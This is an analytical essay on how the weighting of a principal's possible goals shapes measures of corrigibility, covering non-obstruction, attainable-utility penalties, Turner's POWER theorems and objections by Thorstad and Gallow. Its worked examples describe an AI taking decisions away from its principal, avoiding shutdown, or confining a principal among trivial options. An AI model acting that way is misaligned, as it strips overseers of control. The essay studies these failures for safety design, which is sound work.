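# Choosing the distribution over a principal's possible goals in measures of corrigibility

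## Where possible goals enter a measure of corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it leaves people able to stop it, change its instructions, or replace the objective its builders gave it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, 2015) introduced the notion and called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. A system that pursues a fixed objective usually has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off or giving it a different objective, because it would then do worse on its current one.

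The principal is the person or group, such as a developer, user or committee, who must remain able to correct the system. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building models whose overriding objective is to empower a designated human principal to guide, correct and control them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "corrigibility" narrowly to mean cooperation with corrective interventions, and more broadly to include helping to keep developers or users informed and in control. An engineer can test the narrow sense with a shutdown button. The broader sense is a matter of degree, and several researchers have tried to measure it by working out how well the principal could pursue a range of goals while the AI runs. Such a measure requires choosing which goals to include and how much weight to give each one.

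A measure of corrigibility counts many possible goals because the designer does not know the principal's real one. If a designer could write down what the principal wants, the obvious choice would be to build an AI that pursues it. Potham and Harms doubt that anyone can, because human values are tacit, depend on context and change over time. Heitzig and Potham (2026) go further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They design an objective for an AI that has no beliefs about what people actually want, only a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal.

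Potham and Harms give an example in which an AI can act sensibly without finding out what its principal wants. The AI notices that the refrigerator door is open. The principal may have forgotten to close it, or may want the food to warm up. If the AI closes the door and the principal did want warm food, the principal can open it again and has lost a little time. If the AI leaves it open and the principal had forgotten, the food spoils, and nobody can reverse that. Closing the door and telling the principal does tolerably well in either case.

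Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generalised the argument in *Conservative Agency*. Their example is a factory robot with a badly specified objective. If the robot spills paint, it sets back every aim that requires a clean floor, and if it wrecks an expensive machine, it sets back every product the machine could have made. The correct objective is probably among the aims that suffer, so a designer who protects the ability to pursue many objectives has a good chance of protecting the correct one too. They tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a target without, for instance, pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. They penalised the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals, and as few as five such goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

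That result is encouraging, but the tests used tiny rooms in which nearly any goal requires the agent to be able to move about, so they fall far short of showing that random goals can stand in for a person's. The version of the method that learned without a model of its surroundings also failed the test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch, because the penalty compared the agent's options only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

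There is another reason to measure the principal's prospects and not only whether the off-switch works. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that an agent that accepts every update to its goal may still do significant damage before anyone requests one. An AI that hurt a random person each day and never resisted shutdown would be corrigible in the narrow sense but undesirable.

### Attainable utility and non-obstruction

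A goal, in these measures, is a function that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better satisfy the goal. The literature also calls it a payoff function, reward function or value function. Attainable utility is the expected score an agent would get on a goal if it tried to achieve that goal from the present situation. Suppose a goal assigns 1 if a traveller catches the last train and 0 otherwise. If a traveller who set out now would catch it nine times in ten, the attainable utility of that goal is 0.9, whether or not the traveller wants to catch the train.

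Authors differ on whose ability they measure and how well they assume that agent acts. Turner and colleagues measure the AI's own ability, defining attainable utility as the score under the best possible course of action. A measure of corrigibility would more naturally use the principal's ability. Because principals make mistakes, it then needs a principal's policy function, a model that takes in a goal and returns what the principal would actually do if they had it, errors included. Heitzig and Potham build such a model into their measure. One consequence is that their AI would not offer people an enormous menu of options, since people choose badly when they have too many.

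With these pieces one can state a condition that alignment researchers call non-obstruction. In words, switching the AI on must not lower the principal's attainable utility for any goal in a chosen set S. In symbols, let V(P, on) be the expected score on goal P when the AI is on and the principal acts as they would if P were their goal, and let V(P, off) be the same quantity with the AI off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

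V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S.

The AI's policy is the same in all of these comparisons, and only the principal's conduct varies with P. An AI that simply brings about a particular outcome will fail for every goal that the principal could have served better alone. An AI can pass for a wide set of conflicting goals only if the principal's choices still affect the outcome. The condition therefore also covers a good deal of manipulation without defining it. If a shopper asks an AI for advice and leaves with blue shoes whatever his taste was when he came in, the AI has obstructed nearly every preference he might have had about shoes.

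To be usable, the condition needs a tolerance for trivial losses and a period over which to compare the on and off cases, such as a year. The off case, the baseline, is what the principal could reasonably achieve by their own efforts in that period. S should also exclude contrived goals, since any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

An AI can have either non-obstruction or corrigibility without the other. An AI that hid where no one could reach it and used almost no resources would obstruct hardly anything, but no one could correct it. An AI that accepted every correction would be corrigible, but it might still be obstructive if it worked so fast that the corrections always came too late. Non-obstruction captures most of what people want corrigibility for, but it is not corrigibility in the literal sense.

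### The goal space, the weights and the combining rule

Every measure in this family has three parts that are easy to confuse. The goal space is the set of goals the measure treats as possible. The goal distribution assigns those goals weights that sum to one. The combining rule turns the attainable utilities for all those goals into a single result.

Heitzig and Potham keep the three apart more cleanly than most, because they derive each from its own axioms. For them a goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of those states. Their axiom for the goal space, coverage, requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal. Their axiom for the weights, neutrality, makes a person's power depend only on how the person's abilities are spread over the goals, and never on which goal has which ability. That amounts to equal weights. Further axioms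 fix the combining rule for one person as

power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of C^ζ,

where C is the person's ability to attain the goal (a probability, discounted for delay) and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. The exponent expresses a preference for reliability: someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. With k goals that the person can attain for sure, the formula gives log₂ k, so that each doubling of the options adds one unit.

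The penalty in Turner and colleagues has the same three parts with different contents. The designer supplies a finite set of goals, all weighted equally. The combining rule adds up the absolute changes in attainable utility that an action causes, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses because the penalty measures the AI's own ability to pursue goals. An AI that dodges a shutdown becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method seven years later and still has the designer supply the goals. It criticises the method on several counts, including the computation needed to find a best policy for each goal and the lack of any principled way to set the strength of the penalty.

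| Measure | Whose ability | Goal space | Weights | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | the principal's | a chosen set S | none | no loss on any goal |
| Turner and colleagues | the AI's | a finite set from the designer | equal | sum of absolute changes against doing nothing |
| Heitzig and Potham | each person's | sets of states that together cover every state | equal | logarithm of the summed abilities, each raised to the power ζ |

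The scale of a goal's payoffs can also act as a weight. If one goal's payoffs are twice as large as the others', it contributes twice as much to any average, as if the designer had doubled its weight. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by a measure of the agent's total ability, which removes the overall scale but not differences in scale between goals. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by using probabilities of success, which always lie between 0 and 1.

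Non-obstruction, in the first row of the table, has no weights because it does not average over goals. A loss on any one goal in S violates it, however large the gains on the others. Readers most often go wrong by treating it as a requirement that the principal be no worse off on average. Measures of power do average. For example, POWER, defined by Alexander Turner and co-authors, is the normalised average of optimal value over a goal distribution. If the principal loses on no goal in S, then no weighted average over S can fall, whatever the weights. But an average can rise even when the principal loses everything on a particular goal.

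### Four outcomes and three kinds of conduct

A small example makes the difference visible, and it also shows how much can hang on a single weight. The world can end in one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D. There are four possible goals, and each pays 1 for exactly one outcome and 0 for the rest. "Goal A" is the goal that pays for outcome A, and so on. The AI has three courses open to it:

- LEAVE ALONE. The AI does nothing. The principal can go for A or B, and succeeds 8 times in 10.
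- OPEN. The AI destroys A for good, and in doing so makes B, C and D available. The principal gets whichever of these three they choose, with certainty.
- DECIDE. The AI brings about A itself. The principal has no choice left.

The principal's attainable utilities follow directly.

| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAVE ALONE | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| OPEN | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
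| DECIDE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now let the designer put weight p on goal A and split the remainder equally, so that B, C and D get (1 − p)/3 each. To find the average for a course of action, one multiplies each entry in its row by the weight of the goal and adds:

- LEAVE ALONE: 0.8p + 0.8(1 − p)/3, which simplifies to (4 + 8p)/15
- OPEN: 3 × (1 − p)/3 = 1 − p
- DECIDE: p

An AI that maximises the average takes whichever course has the highest score. OPEN and LEAVE ALONE tie when 1 − p = (4 + 8p)/15, which gives p = 11/23 (about 0.478). DECIDE and LEAVE ALONE tie when p = (4 + 8p)/15, which gives p = 4/7 (about 0.571). The AI therefore chooses OPEN when p is below 11/23, LEAVE ALONE when p is between 11/23 and 4/7, and DECIDE when p is above 4/7.

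| Weight p on goal A | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN | DECIDE | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal weights) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | OPEN |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.45 | OPEN |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 | LEAVE ALONE |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.60 | DECIDE |

The world is the same in every row of this table, including the AI's abilities and information and the principal's chance of success. Yet raising p from 0.45 to 0.60 changes the AI's behaviour from enlarging the principal's options to removing them. A principal who wants A has no chance of getting it when p is 0.47 and an 80 per cent chance when p is 0.49. One who wants B can have it for certain at 0.47 but can do nothing to get it at 0.60, even though the designer still thought it quite possible that the principal wanted something other than A. An average over possible goals therefore recommends DECIDE, which is plainly incorrigible,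 once the weights are lopsided enough.

DECIDE wins only because the principal is fallible. If the principal always succeeded under LEAVE ALONE, that option would score p + (1 − p)/3, which exceeds p whenever p is below 1, so the AI would never have grounds to take over. If the principal succeeds 9 times in 10, p has to reach 0.75 before DECIDE wins. If the success rate is below 3 in 4, LEAVE ALONE never scores highest, whatever the value of p. The model of the principal's mistakes therefore affects the result as much as the goal distribution does, and a designer who underestimates the principal's competence will get an AI that is more likely to take over.

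The combining rule matters as well. Suppose the designer keeps the weights but squares each attainable utility before averaging. This is Heitzig and Potham's rule with ζ = 2 and unequal weights. (They suggest unequal weights as a way to let an AI use what it learns about people's goals.) The certain outcomes keep their value of 1, but 0.8 falls to 0.64. LEAVE ALONE then never scores highest, so the cautious middle band disappears. The AI opens options for every p below a half and decides for every p above it.

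Non-obstruction gives a different result again. Let LEAVE ALONE be the baseline, since it amounts to the AI being off, and let S contain all four goals. OPEN fails because it lowers the score on goal A from 0.8 to 0, and DECIDE fails because it does the same to goal B. Only LEAVE ALONE passes, whatever the value of p, because the condition does not depend on p. Under equal weights, this means forgoing OPEN, which would have raised the average from 0.40 to 0.75. The designer can still change the result by choosing a different S. If S excludes goal A, OPEN passes. If S excludes goal B instead, DECIDE passes, because the principal could not have reached C or D alone and so loses nothing on either.

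A designer who wants to use such a measure therefore has several decisions to make, and their order matters. It helps to know first how much the choice of distribution can change the verdict in general, a question on which there are theorems about POWER. The designer then needs to choose the goal space, since weights need goals to attach to and non-obstruction needs its S. The simplest way to set the weights is to treat all goals alike. The alternatives are to favour goals with short descriptions or to learn the weights from what the principal says and does. The designer then has to decide whether to average over goals or protect each one separately, and both options assume something about what people value.

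## What the power theorems show about the choice of distribution

In the four-outcome example, moving two hundredths of the weight onto goal A was enough to change what the AI did. An example with only four outcomes is contrived, so a designer would want to know whether the distribution matters as much in general. The closest thing to a general answer is a set of theorems by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They were asking a different question, whether a highly intelligent agent would tend to gather power whatever its objective, or whether people who expect this are reading human drives into machines. To answer it, they defined a measure called POWER, which is also a natural candidate for scoring how much a principal can still achieve.

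### How POWER works

The agent moves through a world with a finite number of states. At each step it takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the outcome may depend partly on chance. A goal here assigns each state a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Rewards are multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, for every step the agent has to wait. The optimal value V*(s) of a state s is the largest expected total of discounted rewards an agent could collect by starting there.

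Now draw a goal R from a goal distribution, and let E stand for the average over such draws. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot affect the reward for the state it is already in. The weights on future steps are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front is the inverse of this sum, so it turns the total reward the agent can secure into a weighted average per step. Without this factor, the value would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

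Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, every future step brings the same reward, so the state's POWER is the average draw, 1/2. In a second state, the agent can either stay for good or move to a neighbouring state and stay there for good, so it chooses whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two draws falls below x with probability x², which gives an average, and so a POWER, of 2/3. In a third state in the same environment, the agent can stay, or it can step to a neighbouring state but must come straight back. This state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls towards 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1. It is lower than 2/3 because the agent can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step.

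By the same reasoning, n lasting options give n/(n + 1). Three options give 3/4 and ninety-nine give 0.99, so beyond a handful, further options add little. This depends on drawing rewards uniformly. If each state's reward is instead 1 with probability 1 in 100 and 0 otherwise, n options give 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Two options are then worth almost exactly twice as much as one, and a hundred are worth about 0.63. Both distributions treat all states alike, but the hundredth option adds almost nothing under the first and still matters under the second.

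POWER also responds mainly to irreversible losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. An inconvenience that a principal could undo at the next step would therefore barely change the principal's POWER score.

Turner and colleagues state that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution" and give an extreme case. If all the weight is on the goal that gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The state with two lasting options has a POWER of 0, because no route leads from it to shutdown. Their theorems are meant to specify the sense in which shutdown still leaves an agent with less power than two lasting options do.

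### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Their solution is to look at a distribution together with all its relabelled versions, which make up its orbit. A relabelling shuffles which states get which rewards and changes nothing else. A single goal also has an orbit, since it amounts to a distribution with all its weight on that goal.

The follow-up paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. The same count holds for any three different numbers, so in every such orbit the goals that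 favour staying alive outnumber those that favour dying by two to one.

"Most" has a precise and rather weak meaning in the theorems. State s has at least as much POWER as state t "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many members give s strictly more POWER as give t strictly more. An even split satisfies the condition. The count ignores ties and weights all other members equally, however plausible or implausible they are as descriptions of anybody's goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur in practice than others.

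The theorem's main condition is that swapping some pairs of state labels turns the options worth taking at t into a subset of the options available at s. When this holds, s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions, at every discount rate. To prove this, the theorem applies the same swap to any distribution that gives t more POWER than s, which produces another distribution in the same orbit that gives s more. Each distribution that gives t more POWER is thus paired with its own counterpart that gives s more, so such distributions can never be a majority of the orbit.

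If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has a single member. The state with more options then always has at least as much POWER. The theorem therefore gives a definite ranking to a designer who treats every state alike. If the designer thinks some states are more likely to matter than others, the theorem shows only that the ranking holds for most relabellings of the distribution, and the designer must work out the ranking for the actual distribution separately.

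POWER is also an average over goals, so an action that increases it need not be one that most goals favour. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, under independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of goals. Those goals gain more from it, on average, than the other goals gain from the alternative.

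Turner and Tadepalli extended the theorems in two directions. First, they showed that the agent need not be optimal, as long as its decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that relabelling its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, as changing the rewards redirects a reinforcement-learning system. An early system called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its rewards could not redirect it to the other rooms. A system that explores better can be redirected. Second, they showed that if there are n suitable relabellings, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that lead to the larger set of outcomes as settings that lead to the smaller one.

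### The four-outcome example again

Four distributions each put all their weight on a single outcome. They form one orbit, because relabelling the outcomes turns any of them into any other. Under each, the average is the principal's attainable utility for that one goal. OPEN is therefore ahead of LEAVE ALONE under three of the four, while LEAVE ALONE is ahead under the distribution on A.

The theorem does not quite cover the example because the principal sometimes makes errors. If the principal never failed, the theorem would apply directly. LEAVE ALONE would offer A and B, OPEN offers B, C and D, and swapping the labels A and C would place the smaller set inside the larger one.

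Less extreme distributions behave in the same way. A distribution that gives one outcome a weight of 0.6 and splits the rest equally among the other three also has an orbit of four members, one for each outcome that could receive the 0.6.

| Outcome with weight 0.6 | LEAVE ALONE | OPEN | DECIDE | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.60 | DECIDE |
| B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.13 | OPEN |
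| C | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.13 | OPEN |
| D | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.13 | OPEN |

OPEN is again ahead of LEAVE ALONE in three cases out of four. But if the designer's own distribution is the one in the top row, an AI maximising the principal's average attainable utility will take the decision away from the principal, so this majority doesn't show that the AI will open options. The other three rows describe principals with different goals, and their number would make no difference to this principal even if they outnumbered the top row a thousand to one.

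A designer who uses the count anyway is treating every relabelling as equally likely, which amounts to adopting equal weights. Averaging each column over the four rows gives 0.40 for LEAVE ALONE, 0.75 for OPEN and 0.25 for DECIDE, exactly the scores under equal weights. Choosing equal weights may be reasonable, but it needs a separate argument, because the theorem does not justify it.

Counting distributions leaves out how much a principal stands to lose, which matters a great deal for this purpose. Among the four single-outcome distributions, DECIDE is ahead when the weight is on A, LEAVE ALONE is ahead when it is on B, and the two tie at zero on C and D. Each course is therefore at least as good as the other on three of the four, or "for most distributions", but their averages under equal weights are far apart, at 0.25 against 0.40.

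### Predicting an AI and scoring a principal

People use goal distributions for two purposes, and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains both. One is to predict what an AI will do when nobody knows its goal. The distribution then represents beliefs about the goal the AI will have, and the theorems concern the behaviour one should expect given those beliefs. The other is to decide how an AI ought to behave towards goals it may be affecting. The penalty in *Conservative Agency* serves this second purpose, since its randomly generated goals were never guesses at the correct objective.

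A measure of corrigibility does the second job, but for the principal's abilities instead of the AI's. Another chapter of the thesis studies a similar situation, a game in which the AI does not know the objective at first and the human communicates it later. The AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the range of plausible objectives. The distribution in that game is a belief about a person, as in prediction, but the AI uses it to decide which options to leave open to that person.

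A distribution over an AI's goals and a distribution over a principal's goals have to meet different standards. A forecaster's distribution over an AI's goals can be wrong in the way a weather forecast can, because training gives the AI whatever goals it has, if any. A designer who scores a principal's control has more latitude. They may know that the principal wants B and still give weight to A, C and D, because the principal may change their mind or because the designer does not want the AI to act on its own opinion of what the principal wants. These weights express a policy about which freedoms to protect, and we judge them by the conduct they produce.

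High POWER is also a reason for concern in an AI, whereas in a principal it is what the measure aims at. The principal's POWER cannot be inferred from the AI's, or the reverse. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others around them. They do cite experiments on a related quantity, empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's actions influence what that person later observes. Agents that minimised a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. These results modestly support scoring the human directly.

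### Objections to the theorems, and replies

Most of the criticism concerns prediction, and some of it does not affect the scoring of principals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems establish the wrong premise. An argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on the claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people. Turner and colleagues mostly prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which becomes dangerous only if the agent is already doing something harmful. Seeking POWER means putting oneself in a better position to achieve one's goals, and an agent might do that for a benign reason, such as saving the whales.

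Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They call the step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources a conjecture, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The objection is strongest against readers who treat the conjecture as a theorem. It does not affect a measure of corrigibility, which does not depend on any assumption about how far anyone will go in pursuit of power.

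In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite an essay Turner wrote the same year, in which he argues that rewards modify an AI during training without ensuring that it will pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, we could infer little about what trained systems want from a theorem about what most reward functions favour. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat the reward function as a setting of the training process, and need only assume that changing the setting redirects the result. They label as speculation the idea that different rewards would also instil different internal goals. A designer scoring a principal can set this problem aside, because the measure uses goals only for scoring and doesn't assume that training put them into the principal.

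Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the most careful philosophical treatment, grants the premise that an AI's goals are random. It considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled from all possible desires. Every possible world is equally desirable on average, high and low values are equally likely, and learning how much the agent wants some worlds reveals nothing about how much it wants the rest. In a single decision, the agent is then as likely to prefer act X to act Y as the reverse. If n acts are available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being the best, so with three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance.

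Gallow does find some convergence. Such an agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. For the result about chance, he also assumes that the desires follow a normal distribution, and he measures an act's certainty by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities it gives to each world. This is 1 when the outcome is certain and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. Acts with a higher value are more likely to come out best. He finds no general lean towards survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that the case for catastrophe as the default gets weak support at best. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the lean towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent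 to preserve its goals.

One can answer that Gallow's even odds between two acts are compatible with strong tendencies among groups of acts. In the four-outcome world with random desires, the agent is equally likely to prefer either outcome in any pair, but its favourite will be B, C or D three times in four. Similarly, if most of the plans open to an agent begin with gathering resources, most of the best ones may too, even though no single plan is more likely to be preferred than any other. Gallow's own third bias is a result in this direction.

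Much also depends on Gallow's decision to let the agent care about which act it performed as well as where it ends up, which is a choice about which goals to admit. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he thought the place to object was his way of spreading probability over desires, and he asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. Among people trying to predict AI behaviour, too, the dispute is ultimately about which distribution to choose.

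Thorstad's other objections also apply to scoring principals. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. One can relabel any desirable reward function into many undesirable ones, but designers do not choose reward functions by relabelling. He argues that the theorems show at most that some judgement should go into the design.

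The 2026 paper adds the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One of the two ways to assign these values to the two acts makes robbery the best option. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. The proportion rises from one half to three quarters, although the person is no more likely to commit a crime.

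Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. In an online exchange involving Elstner, one participant made the narrower criticism that the theorems show what happens if one selects from a whole ensemble of agents, which is weaker than showing that a given agent will seek power. The other agreed that this is true of Turner's work, but pointed to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards agents that have undergone training. Those who use the theorems for prediction can therefore reply that evidence about training can help show whether a given agent will seek power.

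For a principal, the equivalent evidence would be about people, and a person is not a random draw from an orbit. A hospital administrator who might want shorter waiting times or lower costs is not equally likely to want longer waiting times or higher costs. Thorstad's point that facts about relabelled goals are weak evidence about a given agent is, if anything, stronger here, because we know far more about human beings than about the goals of future machines. The designer may still ignore some of that knowledge for the policy reasons given above.

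### What carries over to a fallible principal

The structural fact behind the theorems does carry over. If two principals are equally competent and one can bring about everything the other can and more, the first has at least as high an attainable utility for every goal. Relabelling extends this to sets of options that do not overlap, but the result then holds only for most goals. However, POWER assumes that principals use their options perfectly, which they do not.

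Turner and colleagues discuss the difficulty in an appendix. Some course of action would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They replace the optimal policy with a function that takes in a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows of, which is in effect the principal's policy function. This can make a large difference. In their example, one state leads to two end states, each easy to find. Another leads to three, but all except two of an astronomically large number of actions lead to the same end state.

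With independent uniform rewards, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that finds only the end states it is likely to stumble on still gets 2/3 in the first state, but gets 1/2 in the second because it can find only one end state there. Under the theorem, the second state has more POWER, but a principal of ordinary abilities is better off in the first. An AI that maximised idealised POWER on such a person's behalf would move them from the first state to the second, leaving them with one usable option instead of two.

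The example that Thorstad's 2026 paper relies on most is a greater worry for scoring than for prediction. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and each state corresponds to some harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that the agent should enter it for most reward functions. Thorstad says that either this is true, and we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike and value them alike. He has some sympathy with the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

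Someone forecasting AI behaviour can set aside goals that depend on trivial differences between states, since few systems will have such goals. But a designer who scores a principal by POWER with independent uniform rewards makes those differences part of the objective. A principal who could remain in any of the ninety-nine states of a Dreamland scores 0.99, while one with two substantial and lasting alternatives scores 0.67. An AI maximising that score would have reason to shut its principal in a room with ninety-nine trivial choices. The problem comes partly from the weights and partly from the list of states, because the score depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. No distribution can fix a measure if its goals distinguish outcomes that are equivalent to the principal or ignore differences the principal cares about.

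## Deciding what counts as a possible goal

Before assigning weights to goals, a designer has to decide what the goals are about, what scale their payoffs use, which goals to leave out, and how well the principal would pursue each one. It is easy to settle these questions by default, but any of them can change what the AI does even if the weights stay the same.

### Outcomes, states and histories

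Some goals depend only on the final outcome, like those of the traveller who wants the last train and the principals in the four-outcome example. Others, such as the goals used to define POWER, give a number to every state along the way. The most general goals score a whole history, meaning everything the agent did and observed, in order. Unlike goals over final outcomes, goals over histories can distinguish an honest election victory from a stolen one that puts the same person in office.

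Histories include the other two types as special cases, so choosing them leaves out the fewest possible goals, but it also causes a problem. Suppose an agent controls a panel of four lights, all off, with a switch under each. It first decides whether to cut the power to the panel permanently, then presses one switch at each of three steps. If the power is on, each press turns the light above that switch on or off. If the power is cut, the switches still move but the lights stay off.

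Suppose first that goals depend only on the final pattern of lights. With the power on, three presses can leave exactly one light on or exactly three, giving eight possible patterns. With the power cut, the panel always ends dark. If we assign nine different numbers to these nine endings in every possible order, the dark panel gets the highest number in one ninth of the assignments, so eight goals favour keeping the power on for every one that favours cutting it.

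If goals depend on everything the agent sees, the lean toward keeping the power on gets stronger. The agent can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different sequences of patterns with the power on, but only one with it cut.

But if goals also depend on which switches the agent pressed, the lean against cutting the power disappears. An agent that has cut the power can still press the dead switches in 64 different sequences, each of which now counts as a different history. There are then 64 histories with the power cut and 64 with it on, so half of the shuffles favour cutting it. A goal that rewards pressing the third dead switch twice and then the first counts as much as any other, and an agent with a random goal of this kind would appear to act at random.

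The same holds in any world without chance events where the agent always has the same number of actions available, even if those actions achieve little. Every history that starts with one action can then be paired with a history that starts with the other. Goals defined without reference to the agent's actions break this balance, because they merge all the futures in which the agent presses dead switches into one.

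An old experiment with chess programs shows the tendency when goals do concern the outside world. A program that scores positions with random numbers plays at random if it looks only one move ahead. But with the same random scoring, programs that look further ahead beat those that look less far. They tend to reach positions where they have more legal moves, because more possible positions give more chances of a high score, and having many legal moves is useful in real chess.

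A measure can also depend on histories through its definition of a state. Suppose a model of a customer-service chatbot defines the state as the full transcript, including any messages the chatbot sent after the customer closed the browser. If each transcript gets an independent reward, every state has the same POWER, whether or not the customer is still reading.

Defining goals over whole histories brings back the Dreamland problem for a measure of corrigibility. A prisoner can pace, hum and count bricks in a vast number of orders, and if each order counts as a different outcome, a cell can score as well as freedom. Non-obstruction instead becomes too strict. If S contains every goal over histories, some of those goals can be achieved only if nobody switches the AI on, so every AI fails.

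Goals therefore need to ignore some differences, usually by depending only on selected features of the world. The choice of features then matters as much as the choice of weights. For example, an agent can go left into one of two rooms or right into one of three. If each goal gives every room its own random value, three fifths of goals favour going right. If goals depend only on the shape in the room, and both rooms on the left contain a triangle while those on the right contain a circle or a star, two thirds favour going right. If goals depend only on whether the agent is alive, half favour death, even when the agent has a thousand ways to stay alive and only one way to die.

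Features can also miss the harm the designer was worried about. Turner gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise it for kicking credit cards. Scoring many goals is meant to make listing such penalties unnecessary, but the lost card will affect the score only if at least one goal depends on being able to find it.

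### Putting goals on a common scale

If a goal's payoffs all become ten times larger, the course of action that suits it best stays the same. A count of how many goals favour each course is therefore unaffected by scale. An average is not, as the four-outcome example shows. With equal weights, OPEN has the highest average, at 0.75. Now let goal A pay 10 instead of 1 for outcome A, and leave everything else alone:

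- LEAVE ALONE: (8 + 0.8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.2
- OPEN: (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75
- DECIDE: (10 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5

DECIDE now wins, although the weights are still equal and nothing about the world has changed. If goal A's payoff for outcome A is m, OPEN wins when m is below 2.75, LEAVE ALONE wins between 2.75 and 4, and DECIDE wins above 4, so a smaller factor would have been enough. Multiplying the payoff of goal B, C or D by ten would not have changed the winner from OPEN.

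The designer cannot tell from the principal's behaviour whether a goal's values should be multiplied by 1 or by 10. In the standard theory of expected utility, a person's choices among gambles determine their goal only up to a choice of zero point and unit. Changing a goal's zero point does not affect how courses of action compare when averaged over possible goals, because it adds the same amount to each of them. Changing its unit does affect the comparison, because it changes how much that goal counts in the average, so the designer has to choose a unit.

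One formal measure of corrigibility limits the values of every goal to the same range, such as −100 to 100. Without a common bound, the measure would arbitrarily give more weight to goals with larger numbers, and goals with no upper limit cause further problems.

Even with a common bound, a designer must decide whether to stretch each goal to fill the range. Suppose a queen, Alice, rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. Stretching her ratings would make pizza 100, broccoli −100 and cake about −8. The proposal with the common bound deliberately does not do this. Stretching assumes that the outcomes under consideration include everything Alice cares about, so that the best of them is as good as anything could be for her, but dinner is only one part of her life. If the designer also stretched her ratings of wall paint, which might run from −2 to 3, an AI would treat her choice of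 paint as mattering as much as her choice of food.

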